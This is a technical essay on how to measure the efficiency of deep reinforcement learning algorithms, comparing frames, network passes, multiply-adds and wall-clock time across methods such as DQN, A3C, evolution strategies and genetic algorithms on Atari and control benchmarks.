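Data efficiency is measured by how much data an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score, so it depends on that score. For example, Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with a well-tuned version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used six simulated control problems, such as walking, swimming and balancing a pole, and trained networks of the same size with both methods.

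TRPO ran for 5 million timesteps, where a timestep is one decision by the simulated robot. Salimans and colleagues then counted how many timesteps ES and TRPO each needed to reach 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of TRPO's improvement over that run. The table gives ES's number divided by TRPO's, so a value below 1 means ES needed fewer timesteps.

| Share of TRPO's progress | Walker2d | Hopper | InvertedDoublePendulum | InvertedPendulum | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
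|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 5.69 | 3.64 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 8.02 | 6.05 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 7.88 | 6.94 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

At the 25% level, ES is more data-efficient than TRPO in all six tasks. At the 100% level, it is more efficient in three and less efficient in the other three, two of them by a wide margin. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, ES reached the 25% level after 643,000 steps and TRPO after 1.55 million. TRPO then needed another 3.3 million steps to reach the 100% level, while ES needed another 37 million.

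The scoring may explain part of this. In the standard versions of Walker2d and Hopper, the robot earns a point for every step it stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps. The 25% levels were 958 and 877 points, which a robot could earn largely by standing still. ES may have reached them quickly by learning to stand, then taken longer to learn to walk.

In Swimmer, ES needed 0.30 times as many steps as TRPO to reach TRPO's final score. TRPO used almost as many steps for the last quarter of its progress as for the first three quarters, while ES covered the last quarter in about 160,000 steps. The table can't show which method would do better beyond that score, because TRPO's final score is the highest target in every task.

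Salimans and colleagues summarise the results as a data penalty of less than 10 times on the hard tasks and a data saving of up to 3 times on the simple ones. That is accurate for the top performance level, but readers who want a policy of middling quality need the other rows of the table. They report a similar range on Atari, where ES matched A3C's final performance in most games with 3 to 10 times as much data.

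### Atari 100k

Atari 100k, the best-known test of data efficiency, fixes the amount of experience instead of the score. It comes from the paper that introduced SimPLe and gives an agent 100,000 decision steps in each of 26 games. It is meant to show which methods could learn where experience is costly, risky or slow to collect. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory, so the benchmark tests how much an agent can learn from a little play in fairly tractable games.

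Researchers usually summarise the results with the *interquartile mean* (IQM). They pool the human-normalised scores of all runs in all games, discard the top and bottom quarters and average the rest. This reduces the influence of games such as Breakout and Boxing, where agents can score many times higher than the human reference.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, compared 12 agents on the benchmark. Their own agent trains several Q-networks together, lets each one evaluate actions that another has chosen, and resets any layer in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. Five of the 12 show the range:

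| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 35.0% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| DreamerV3 | 112.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| DIAMOND | 145.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| BBF | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% |

The new agent has the higher median and IQM, and BBF has the higher mean. The IQM lead is only 2.5 points, so statistical error matters. The table also omits the strongest competitors. EfficientZero (2021) has a mean of 190% and a median of 116% on the same games, both higher than the 2026 agent's. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, the successor to EfficientZero, as the state of the art. The paper excludes it from the comparison because, unlike the other agents, it searches through possible future moves before each action. Restricting a comparison to similar methods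 is reasonable, but it shows only which of those methods is best.

The other agents' figures also vary between papers. *NASDAQ* lists DreamerV3 with a mean of 125% rather than 112%, probably because the DreamerV3 paper went through several versions. Feigenbaum and colleagues measured an IQM of 84% for BBF, compared with 104.5% in the table above. They ran BBF with two gradient updates per decision step to save computation, while its best published result used eight.

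MeanQ-BBF trains five copies of BBF and averages their value estimates. It reached 96% at two updates per step, so the fair comparison is with BBF's 84% at the same setting. The improvement took about 8.1 times as many GPU-hours as BBF, which the frame count doesn't show. A single network of about the same total size as the five copies reached only 72%, worse than ordinary BBF, and used 14 times as many GPU-hours.

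### Results at larger budgets

The ranking of the agents changes with more experience. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports scores after 10 million game frames, which is about two days of play and 25 times the Atari 100k budget. DreamerV3 has a mean score of 374%, the paper's own agent ULD 254%, Rainbow 108%, DQN 25% and PPO −9%, which is slightly worse than random play. PPO discards its experience soon after using it, and two days of play is evidently too little for it here.

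Clark and colleagues added their memory method, RISE, to the agent Beyond the Rainbow (BTR) and raised its IQM at 200 million frames by 35.6%. They describe the combination as the best-performing algorithm that one high-end desktop computer can train within a day. They use sticky actions and report the final network's score instead of the best score found in training. Both choices make their results harder to compare with results on Atari 100k, where some papers, such as *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), turn sticky actions off.

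Four games from their results, with MEME, a DeepMind agent from 2023, for comparison:

| Game | Human | DQN | Rainbow | BTR | BTR + RISE | DreamerV3 | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 2,803 | 16,547 | 221,819 | 332,399 | 441,763 | 843,494 |
| Beam Rider | 16,926 | 5,203 | 6,084 | 75,190 | 110,521 | 37,073 | 54,395 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 483 | 8,310 | 13,768 | 40,341 | 41,888 | 137,638 |
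| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1,852 | 2,890 |

With the same 200 million frames, the four newest agents score about 7 to 300 times as much as DQN in the first three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, BTR still scores nothing after 38 days of play. The number of frames such an agent would need to reach even a modest score is unknown, and the agent might never reach one.

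Lintunen and Machado (2026) work on these games in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns which parts of a game are hard to reach from one another and trains multi-step skills for moving between them, without needing the game's score. It can then choose a whole skill as a single decision. On ten games that need difficult exploration or long-term planning, it has the best results of any agent trained on a *single stream* of experience (one copy of the game). Its largest gains are in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

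The restriction to a single stream matters for data efficiency because a frame count doesn't distinguish between one long game and hundreds of copies played at once. An agent that plays many copies can explore different parts of the game at the same time, but a single robot can't gather data in parallel.

### How fast data efficiency has improved

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, estimated that data efficiency on Atari had doubled every 10 to 18 months. Dorner defined an algorithm's data efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score, so halving the frames needed doubles the efficiency.

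Dorner used published learning curves instead of running new experiments. Dorner searched for papers that reported median human-normalised scores on the 57-game Atari benchmark and noted where each curve first reached the final score of an earlier agent. Each paper gave one data point, the fewest frames any algorithm had needed to reach that score by the paper's publication date. A paper that set no record repeated the previous best, so periods of stagnation slowed the estimated trend. Dorner fitted an exponential curve to these points.

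The doubling time was 11 months for reaching DQN's score, 10 for Double DQN's, 15 for Dueling DQN's and 18 for the score of C51, a later agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns. The estimate depends on the target, and progress looks slower with harder targets.

Researchers were also using far more data. The largest Atari budgets grew from 200 million game frames in 2015 to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. (Two hundred million frames is 38.6 days of play, not 38.6 hours as Dorner writes.) The best median score doubled every 12 months with no limit on frames, and every 23 months with frames fixed at 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more data.

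There are several reasons to treat the doubling times as rough:

- Learning curves are noisy, so the first crossing of a score may be a lucky fluctuation. Published plots were sometimes too coarse to read accurately.
- Curves rarely reached the maximum scores that the same papers reported. The gap was especially large for DQN, the baseline, which may exaggerate later progress.
- Progress came in bursts. It nearly stopped in 2016, and by 2020 the record for the full set of games dated from 2018.
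- Some gains came from tuning. Rainbow needed over 10 times fewer frames at low budgets once researchers adjusted its settings, mainly by updating the network more often.

Results from the next few years fit the trend well. In late 2021, EfficientZero used 500 times less data than DQN, judged by median score. That is about nine doublings of data efficiency in the 80 months after DQN's publication in early 2015, or one every nine months. In 2023, BBF matched DQN's final score with fewer than 800,000 game frames, a 250-fold reduction and about one doubling a year. The EfficientZero comparison probably overstates the pace, because it leaves out the games that need the most exploration.

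Since then the trend seems to have slowed, at least for small budgets. If data efficiency had kept doubling every 11 months after EfficientZero, an agent in late 2026 would match DQN after about 9,000 game frames, or two and a half minutes of play. None of the recent results above suggests that agents can do this. Atari 100k papers report scores at 400,000 frames, so they don't directly measure how few frames an agent needs to match DQN. But the IQM of leading agents without lookahead search rose only from 104.5% in 2023 to 107.0% in 2026, and both agents have a lower median than EfficientZero had in 2021.

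Data efficiency could not keep doubling at the same pace forever. Dorner found that it doubled even faster in robot-control tasks learned from images, and pointed out that naively extrapolating the trend in one of them would have an agent learning to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

### When experience is expensive

In many simulators, generating experience takes little time or money. Bellemare and colleagues ran the Atari emulator at 6,000 frames per second. At that speed, 200 million frames take about nine hours on one processor core and under six minutes on a hundred. Dorner cites a system that trained on the 3D environment DeepMind Lab at up to 2.4 million frames per second, for about $25 per billion frames. At that price, reducing a run from 200 million frames to 400,000 saves about $5.

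Real machines are slow, fragile and expensive to run. If a robot made 20 decisions a second and learned at the rates in the Walker2d experiment, TRPO's 4.8 million steps would take 2.8 days of continuous movement and ES's 37.9 million would take 22 days, not counting falls and repairs. In a fast simulator, running ES on many processors could easily make up the difference.

Slow simulators fall between fast simulators and robots in how hard it is to collect data. A simulator that runs 10,000 decision steps per second produces 100,000 steps in ten seconds, while one that runs ten per second takes nearly three hours. Both are safer than a robot, and researchers can run several copies at once, so the time needed depends largely on how many processors they have.

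The price of a step can reverse the ranking of two methods, as in this invented example. Method X needs 100,000 steps and 8 GPU-hours to reach a useful score, while method Y needs a million steps and 1 GPU-hour. A GPU-hour costs $2. The simulator uses a frame skip of four and costs $25 per billion frames, and the robot takes 20 steps a second and costs $10 an hour.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
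| GPU cost | $16 | $2 |
| Total in the simulator | $16 | $2 |
| Total on the robot | $30 | $141 |

Y costs one-eighth as much as X in the simulator, despite using ten times the data, but nearly five times as much on the robot. For this pair, the break-even price is about $16 per million steps. Below that price, X's extra computation costs more than the experience it saves.

Benchmarks for real robots would give better evidence about such cases, but few researchers used them when Dorner looked. One set of robot tasks from 2018 had only 31 citations, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. Most claims about data efficiency therefore come from simulators, where data are easy to generate, on the assumption that the same methods will reduce the data needed elsewhere.

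Researchers who train a policy in simulation before moving it to a real robot often vary the simulator's physics so that the policy will tolerate differences from reality. Simulated steps are easier to collect than steps on the robot, including those used to calibrate the simulator, so the robot steps can matter more. A single total would hide this difference, so it makes sense to report the two counts separately.

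## Counting forward and backward passes

Frames show how much an agent has played, but two agents with equal frame counts may have done very different amounts of arithmetic. In their 2017 comparison, Such and colleagues therefore listed network passes next to the frames and added them up in a unit they wrote as U:

| | DQN | A3C | ES | GA | GA, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 6 billion |
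| Forward passes | 450 million | 250 million | 250 million | 250 million | 1.5 billion |
| Backward passes | 400 million | 250 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations | 1.25 billion U | 1 billion U | 250 million U | 250 million U | 1.5 billion U |

Such and colleagues evidently calculated these figures from each algorithm's settings, because the settings reproduce all of them except A3C's total.

### The unit U

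Such and colleagues describe "operations" as the sum of forward and backward passes, but they don't define U. Adding the passes one for one would give DQN 850 million. The printed 1.25 billion appears only if each backward pass counts double:

450 million + 2 × 400 million = 1,250 million

1 U is the computation needed for one forward pass, and a backward pass takes 2 U. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of how much computation well-known AI systems used in training, uses the same convention. It counts each training example as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass.

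For the small networks that play Atari, 2 U is slightly too high an estimate for a backward pass. The backward pass does only half its usual work at the first layer, because there is no earlier layer to carry the error to. In DQN's 2015 network, the first layer accounts for about 35% of the arithmetic in a forward pass, so a backward pass takes about 1.65 U and DQN's total is about 1.11 billion U. The rest of this section uses 2 U, as the published figures do.

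### DQN

DQN's figures can be calculated from its frame budget and two settings from DeepMind's 2015 version, which makes one update after every four decisions and uses 32 records in each minibatch.

1. With a frame skip of four, 200 million game frames are 50 million decisions. Each needs a forward pass to choose the action.
2. One update per four decisions makes 12.5 million updates.
3. At 32 records per update, the network processes 400 million training examples.
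4. Each example needs a forward pass and then a backward pass.

This gives 50 + 400 = 450 million forward passes, 400 million backward passes, and 1.25 billion U. The agent needs no forward pass for random exploratory moves, but this reduces the number of forward passes by only about 1%.

Speed measurements agree with these settings. *Doing More with More*, an NVIDIA presentation on large-scale reinforcement learning, lists the original DQN as generating 230 frames per second and training on about 1,800, about eight times as many. The settings give the same ratio, with 32 records trained on for every four decisions, so DQN uses each record about eight times on average before the replay memory discards it.

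The cost per decision is

1 + 3 × (minibatch size / decisions per update) = 1 + 3 × 32/4 = 25 U

Learning takes 24 of the 25 U and acting takes one, so the total computation depends heavily on how often the program updates the network. Updating after every decision would take 97 U per decision, or 4.85 billion U for the same 200 million frames.

### Evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm

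ES and the GA make no backward passes, so only forward passes need counting. Each decision covers four game frames and takes one forward pass, so a billion frames require 250 million U. The GA used 1.5 billion U for six billion frames. Such and colleagues also ran random search, which only tests freshly initialised networks and needs as many U as the GA for the same number of frames.

DQN uses 25 times as many operations per decision as either evolutionary method. Over the whole run it uses only five times as many, because it trained on a fifth of the frames. By 6 billion frames, the GA had used 30 times as many frames as DQN and 1.2 times as many operations.

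### A3C

A3C trains on every decision exactly once. A billion frames should therefore take 250 million forward and 250 million backward passes, which are the numbers in the table. By the rule that reproduces DQN's total, they cost

250 million + 2 × 250 million = 750 million U

Such and colleagues print 1 billion U and don't explain the difference. There are at least two ways to arrive at it.

The first is that A3C makes two forward passes per decision, one to choose the action and one to train on that step. Each decision then takes 4 U, and the total is exactly 1 billion U. This treats A3C the same way as DQN, whose 450 million forward passes include 400 million for training. But the table should then list 500 million forward passes for A3C instead of 250 million.

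The second forward pass is also avoidable in principle. In the pseudocode of Mnih and colleagues, each thread chooses its actions and computes its gradients with the same copy of the weights, so the program could save the intermediate results from choosing the actions and use them for the backward pass. Repeating the forward pass is simpler to program but takes a third more computation.

The 1 billion U may instead belong to a longer run. Salimans and colleagues give 320 million frames for A3C's one-day results. At that rate, the four-day runs whose scores appear in the table would have used 1.28 billion frames, or 320 million decisions. At 3 U each, those decisions come to 960 million U, which rounds to 1 billion. In that case, the frame count and both pass counts are too low.

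The first explanation fits more exactly, but neither paper gives enough detail to confirm it. Depending on which explanation is correct, A3C used three or four times as much network computation as ES for the same billion frames, and 60% or 80% as much as DQN.

### Equal frames or equal computation

Such and colleagues gave A3C and the evolutionary methods about the same number of frames. Salimans and colleagues instead matched ES and A3C by network computation, setting a billion frames against 320 million. The rule confirms that the match was close:

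ES: 1 billion / 4 × 1 U = 250 million U

A3C: 320 million / 4 × 3 U = 240 million U

At 4 U per decision, A3C would have used 320 million U, 28% more than ES. So the two amounts of computation are closest to equal if A3C makes one forward pass per decision.

ES saves computation almost entirely by avoiding backpropagation, and doing without a value function saves very little. In A3C the policy and the value function share every layer except the outputs, so the value function adds only one output unit, with a few hundred weights in a network of over a million. It also adds one forward pass per five-step segment, to compute the value of the last state. These 16 million extra passes in 320 million frames bring A3C to 256 million U, which matches ES slightly better.

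At equal computation, ES beat A3C in 23 games and lost in 28. At equal frames, A3C uses three or four times as much computation as ES. Neither comparison is unfair, but a reader who sees only "1 billion frames" beside both methods would not know that A3C used several times as much computation.

The rule also lets us compare the total computation of ES and A3C. ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C in most games, but used a third as much computation per frame. Its total computation therefore ranged from about the same as A3C's to about 3.3 times as much, so ES didn't save computation overall in these comparisons.

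### Passes missing from the count

The table's largest omission is DQN's forward passes through the target network. Each training example needs one, so the 400 million examples add 400 million forward passes. This raises DQN's total to 850 million forward passes and 1.65 billion U, a third more than the printed figure. Double DQN needs another forward pass per example, because it picks the best next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. That would raise the total to 2.05 billion U.

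A3C's missing passes are the ones at the end of each segment, about 50 million in a billion frames.

For ES, the passes missing from the count come from virtual batch normalisation, which runs the reference images through every perturbed network before it plays. Such and colleagues give these extra passes as one of two reasons the GA runs faster than ES. Salimans and colleagues call the overhead negligible because the reference set is much smaller than the number of steps in a typical episode.

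Both can be right, depending on episode length. In the GA's longer runs, episodes averaged about 3,250 decisions in Enduro and 650 in Gravitar. At those lengths, 100 reference images would add about 3% and 15% to the passes. ES's own episodes will have differed in length, but this range is probably typical.

With these passes included, the totals are:

| Method | Printed | Backward pass at 2 U | With the missing passes |
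|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 200 million frames | 1.25 billion U | 1.25 billion U | 1.65 billion U |
| A3C, 1 billion frames | 1 billion U | 750 million U | 800 million U |
| ES, 1 billion frames | 250 million U | 250 million U | 258–288 million U |
| GA, 1 billion frames | 250 million U | 250 million U | 250 million U |

The table assumes that A3C makes one forward pass per decision for both acting and training. The order of the methods stays the same, but the gap between DQN and the GA widens from a factor of 5 to a factor of 6.6.

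### Work outside the network passes

Training also involves arithmetic outside the passes, such as updating the weights after each backward pass. The optimiser in DQN and A3C uses roughly five simple operations per weight, so one update of a network with 1.7 million weights takes a little less than 1 U. DQN uses 100 U for playing and learning between updates, so the update adds about 1%. A3C uses 15 U for each five-step segment, so the update adds about 6%.

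Such and colleagues say the other reason the GA is faster is that ES has to average the noise vectors. But Salimans and colleagues report that this step took only a small fraction of the total time in all their experiments, even with 1,440 parallel workers.

Averaging the noise vectors takes little computation if it is counted once. The 10,000 perturbed networks form 5,000 pairs, and each pair shares one noise vector. Adding up 5,000 vectors of 1.7 million numbers takes about 8.5 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). Running the 10,000 episodes takes about 61 trillion, even at Gravitar's short average episode length.

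In the parallel algorithm of Salimans and colleagues, every worker rebuilds all the noise vectors and computes the whole sum itself. With 720 workers, each plays about 14 episodes per update, which takes about 85 billion multiply-adds if the episodes are as long as Gravitar's. Computing the sum adds 10% to that, or 2% if the episodes are as long as Enduro's. Doubling the number of workers doubles these percentages, because each worker plays half as many episodes but still adds up all the vectors.

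The evidence with 1,440 workers also comes from a much smaller network. Salimans and colleagues used that many to train a simulated humanoid to walk, and Such and colleagues note that the network in the code released for that task has about 167,000 weights, a tenth as many as the Atari network. Salimans and colleagues expected the step to matter more with very large networks or many more workers, and suggested that each worker could then perturb only some of the weights. So the two papers don't contradict each other. A multiply-add count may still understate how long the step takes, because fetching billions of noise values from memory can take longer than adding them.

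The GA skips the averaging, but when it runs across many machines it has to rebuild networks from their lists of random seeds. After 1,755 generations, the median for Gravitar in the longer runs, rebuilding a network means adding up to 1,755 noise vectors to the starting weights. That takes about 3 billion multiply-adds, the equivalent of 320 forward passes, or half the number in an average episode of that game. A worker can avoid most of this by keeping the 20 parents in memory and adding only the newest mutation.

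The last thing these counts omit is emulation, which is the largest omission for the evolutionary methods. Suppose a processor core performs 10 billion multiply-adds a second and emulates 6,000 frames a second, the speed that Bellemare and colleagues measured. A forward pass of DQN's 2015 network then takes about 0.94 milliseconds, and emulating the four frames between decisions takes 0.67 milliseconds. Emulation adds about 70% to the GA's computation, 24% to A3C's at 3 U per decision, and 3% to DQN's. Omitting it therefore understates the computation of ES and the GA far more than DQN's, because they emulate four frames for every U, 25 times as many as DQN.

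In *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution*, Clune, Stanley and Such (2018) moved the genetic algorithm's forward passes to GPUs. The passes became so fast that the CPU-based emulators could not keep up. The team had to rewrite the software around the emulators, which made the simulation about three times as fast.

### From passes to multiply-adds

U is the amount of computation in one forward pass of a particular network, so it differs between networks. Atari researchers used two main sizes, a small one from DeepMind's 2013 paper and a large one from its 2015 paper.

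The number of multiply-adds in a layer of filters is

positions × filters × weights per filter

The large network's first layer has 32 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels. Each filter covers all four stacked images, so it has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights. It moves across the 84-pixel image in steps of four pixels, which gives (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions in each direction and 400 in all. The layer therefore needs 400 × 32 × 256, or about 3.3 million, multiply-adds. A fully connected layer uses each weight once, so it needs as many multiply-adds as it has weights.

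The same calculation for every layer gives the first two columns below. The third is explained further on.

| Layer | Small network | Large network | Large network, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filters | 1.64 million | 3.28 million | 3.61 million |
| Second filters | 0.66 million | 2.65 million | 3.96 million |
| Third filters | none | 1.81 million | 4.46 million |
| Fully connected | 0.66 million | 1.61 million | 3.96 million |
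| Output, 18 actions | under 0.01 million | 0.01 million | 0.01 million |
| Total multiply-adds | 2.97 million | 9.35 million | 16.01 million |
| Total weights | 0.68 million | 1.69 million | 4.05 million |

One U in the large network therefore equals 3.1 U in the small one. A single paper can use both sizes. Mnih and colleagues used the small network to measure how A3C speeds up with more threads, and the large one for the scores on 57 games. Salimans and colleagues tried both with ES and got better results, on average, from the large one.

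The number of weights is a poor guide to how much computation a pass takes. The fully connected layer has 95% of the large network's weights but accounts for only 17% of its multiply-adds, because a pass uses each filter weight many times and each fully connected weight once.

OpenAI similarly estimated 2.55 million multiply-adds per pass for DQN, below the 2.97 million in the table because it assumed three input images instead of four in the first layer. For the whole training run, OpenAI multiplied this by 5 million updates, 32 examples, 3 for the forward and backward passes, and 2 because a multiply-add is two operations, which gave about 2.3 quadrillion operations. Like the count by Such and colleagues, this total leaves out the target network. It also leaves out the passes for choosing actions. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, and these omissions fall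 within that.

The 2015 version of DQN used 1.25 billion U at 9.35 million multiply-adds each. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that comes to about 23 quadrillion operations, ten times OpenAI's figure for the earlier version. Both figures are for DQN on Atari, but the 2015 version had a larger network and trained on more examples.

### Why the GA's network has over four million weights

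Such and colleagues say they used the large DQN network, and they describe the same filters, strides and 512-unit layer. That network has 1.69 million weights, but they report over 4 million for theirs. They present this size as a main result because many researchers had assumed that a simple genetic algorithm would fail with so many weights.

The most likely explanation is *padding*, a border of zeros that the software adds around an image so that filters can cover its edges. Without padding, the three filter layers of the DQN network produce grids of 20 by 20, 9 by 9 and 7 by 7. With the common "same" padding, the grids are 21 by 21, 11 by 11 and 11 by 11. The fully connected layer then receives 11 × 11 × 64 = 7,744 numbers instead of 3,136, each connected to all 512 units. This alone raises the total to 4.05 million weights, which fits "over 4 million". Such and colleagues don't mention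 padding, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

If it is correct, the extra weights also increase the computation in every pass. A forward pass of the padded network takes about 16 million multiply-adds, 1.7 times as many as the original. The GA's 250 million U then amount to about 4.0 quadrillion multiply-adds, and DQN's 1.25 billion U to 11.7 quadrillion. On this count, the GA did about a third of DQN's work, compared with the fifth that the table implies. After 6 billion frames, it had done about twice as much as DQN, compared with 1.2 times in the table.

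Readers can easily miss differences in computation per pass when a table gives every method the same unit. Reporting the multiply-adds per pass next to the number of passes would show these differences.

### When pass counts mislead

How fast passes run depends on how many the hardware can run together, which even a complete count of multiply-adds does not measure. Clune and colleagues found that a single network ran faster on one CPU core than on a GPU, and that GPUs were worthwhile only when they processed many inputs at once. DQN's training passes are easy to batch because all 32 examples go through the same weights. In the GA, every game has a different network, so Clune and colleagues had to write software that batches passes across networks.

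They measured the same GA workload on one desktop computer with three versions of the software:

| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| 48 CPU cores only | 16 hours |
| Networks batched on GPUs with standard operations | about 8 hours |
| Custom GPU operations and a faster emulator interface | about 4 hours |

The algorithm calls for 250 million passes in every row, while the speed rises from about 4,300 passes a second to about 17,400. Part of the last gain came from avoiding unnecessary passes. Games end at different times, and the standard operations kept running a fixed set of networks even after some of their games had ended. Those passes used the GPU but did not contribute to training, and a count based on decisions doesn't include them.

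Pass counts also leave out the extra memory needed to batch across networks. At four bytes per weight, a generation of 1,000 networks with 4.05 million weights each fills about 16 gigabytes if the GPUs hold all of it at once. DQN's two networks take only about 14 megabytes, but its replay memory of a million images, at 84 by 84 pixels and one byte per pixel, takes about 7 gigabytes. A3C needs neither a generation of networks nor a replay memory.

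Backward passes need extra memory, because the program must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until it has used them. The Atari networks need little, about 22,000 numbers per input. Networks with a memory layer need much more, because the program may have to keep the results for many time steps. Salimans and colleagues expect that dropping backpropagation could reduce memory use by a much larger share than it reduces computation.

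They also argue that forward passes can run on cheaper hardware. A method like ES tolerates low-precision arithmetic, which can bias the gradients in backpropagation. In 2017 it could also run directly on chips designed to run trained networks, such as Google's TPUs, whose limited memory usually ruled out backpropagation. A U of ES may therefore cost less than a U of DQN.

The most important thing that a total hides is how much of the work has to happen in sequence. DQN's 12.5 million updates have to follow one another. Between updates, the agent makes four decisions one after another, because it can't see the next screen until it has acted. The 32 examples in a minibatch can go through the network side by side, but their backward passes must wait for the forward passes. The shortest possible time for one cycle is therefore 4 U for acting, 1 U for the forward passes and 2 U for the backward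 passes:

12.5 million × 7 U = 87.5 million U

If each pass takes a millisecond, the sequence takes about 24 hours, however many processors are available. Designers can reduce this time by splitting each pass among several processors, or by letting the agent keep playing with slightly outdated weights during an update, as Gorila does.

In the GA, only the generations have to follow one another. In Gravitar, a billion frames allow about 290 generations. Each has two rounds of play, one for the whole population and one to re-test the top 10, and no episode can exceed 5,000 decisions. The longest possible sequence is

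290 × 2 × 5,000 = 2.9 million U

or about 48 minutes at a millisecond per pass. The GA needs a fifth of DQN's operations, but with enough processors its network passes could finish about 30 times as fast.

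## Measuring wall-clock time

With enough processors, the GA's network passes could finish about 30 times as fast as DQN's. But a real run also has to emulate the game, move data between processors and wait for the slowest one. Wall-clock time covers all of this, so it is the measure that matters most to someone waiting for a result. It also depends on the machine and the software, so it is harder to compare between papers than frames or passes.

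### Where the time goes

A training program does four kinds of work. *Simulation* runs the game or the physics. *Action selection* includes the forward passes that choose each action and any planning. *Learning* includes the passes on past experience and the weight updates. *Communication* moves weights, gradients or scores between processors, and includes the time some processors spend waiting for others.

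The speeds assumed for one core in the previous section, 10 billion multiply-adds and 6,000 game frames per second, give a rough split of wall-clock time for the Atari methods. The table leaves out communication time because it assumes a single core.

| Method | Time per decision | Simulation | Action selection | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES and GA | 1.6 ms | 42% | 58% | almost none |
| A3C | 3.5 ms | 19% | 27% | 54% |
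| DQN | 24 ms | 3% | 4% | 93% |

An infinitely fast emulator would shorten DQN's run by 3% and the GA's by 42%. A GPU that speeds up learning would greatly shorten DQN's run but not the GA's.

These shares are only a guide, because real systems run well below the assumed speeds. Salimans and colleagues played a billion game frames with ES in about an hour on 720 cores. That is about 390 frames per second per core, while the table implies about 2,500. Some part of the real program was much slower than assumed, so its share of the time would be larger.

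### Timing the parts separately

Measuring the parts is better than estimating them. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures them for a fast version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for robot control. Like DQN, SAC learns from a replay memory, but it trains a separate policy network because a robot's motors can take a continuous range of settings.

They ran everything on one machine with an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D processor and an Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU, and used the sum

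training time = environment time + update time

Environment time covers the simulator and the replay memory. It was measured once for each task and used for every algorithm. Update time covers action selection and learning. It was measured for each algorithm on one representative task and reused for the others. The representative task was a simulated humanoid for most tasks and a walking robot for those that use camera images.

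With 60 tasks and six algorithms, timing every pair would take 360 measurements, while this protocol needs about 70. It also keeps a temporary load on the machine from distorting one algorithm's result. Because it gives a time per step, researchers can use it to convert any published learning curve from steps to hours.

The sum assumes that the parts run one after another. A program that simulates and learns at the same time, as Gorila does, would take less time than the sum. The protocol also counts replay-memory operations as environment time, which it assumes is the same for all algorithms, although PPO has no replay memory. Kim and colleagues consider the differences in update time between tasks negligible. That is reasonable for small networks on a large GPU, where a few more sensor readings hardly change the time.

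Separating simulation time from update time shows how simulator speed can determine which method is faster. In an invented example, method P needs 20 million steps and spends 30 seconds on updates per million steps, while method Q needs 1 million steps and spends 1,000 seconds on updates.

| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator, 20 seconds per million steps | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
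| Slow simulator, 1,000 seconds per million steps | 5.7 hours | 33 minutes |

Both rows compare the same algorithms. They take the same amount of time with the fast simulator, but Q finishes ten times as fast with the slow one.

### Speedup

The *speedup* from running a method on n workers is

speedup = time to reach a score with one worker / time to reach it with n workers

If the work divides perfectly, the speedup is n, and researchers call it *linear*. Dividing the speedup by n gives the *parallel efficiency*. Mnih and colleagues measured speedups for A3C and three value-based methods on seven Atari games and averaged them:

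| Threads | A3C | n-step Q-learning | One-step Sarsa | One-step Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 17.2 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With 16 threads, A3C has an efficiency of 78%. One-step Q-learning has 151%, which looks impossible, since 16 threads can't do more than about 16 times the work of one. The explanation is that the speedup contains two separate ratios:

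speedup = (frames per second with n / frames per second with 1) × (frames needed with 1 / frames needed with n)

One-step Q-learning reached the same score 24.1 times faster with 16 threads than with one. If 16 threads process frames at most 16 times as fast as one thread, the 16-thread run must also have needed at most two thirds as many frames. Mnih and colleagues' plots of score against total frames show the same thing.

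"Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that using more threads reduces the bias of one-step methods. In one-step Q-learning, which DQN uses, a reward directly changes only the estimate for the action just before it and affects the estimates for earlier actions only through many later updates. The n-step methods pass each reward back over several actions at once, and their speedups with 16 threads are closer to 16.

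Poor single-thread performance probably also contributes to the speedup from 16 threads. These methods have no replay memory, so a single thread learns from a stream of nearly identical frames. Parallel copies of the game solve this problem.

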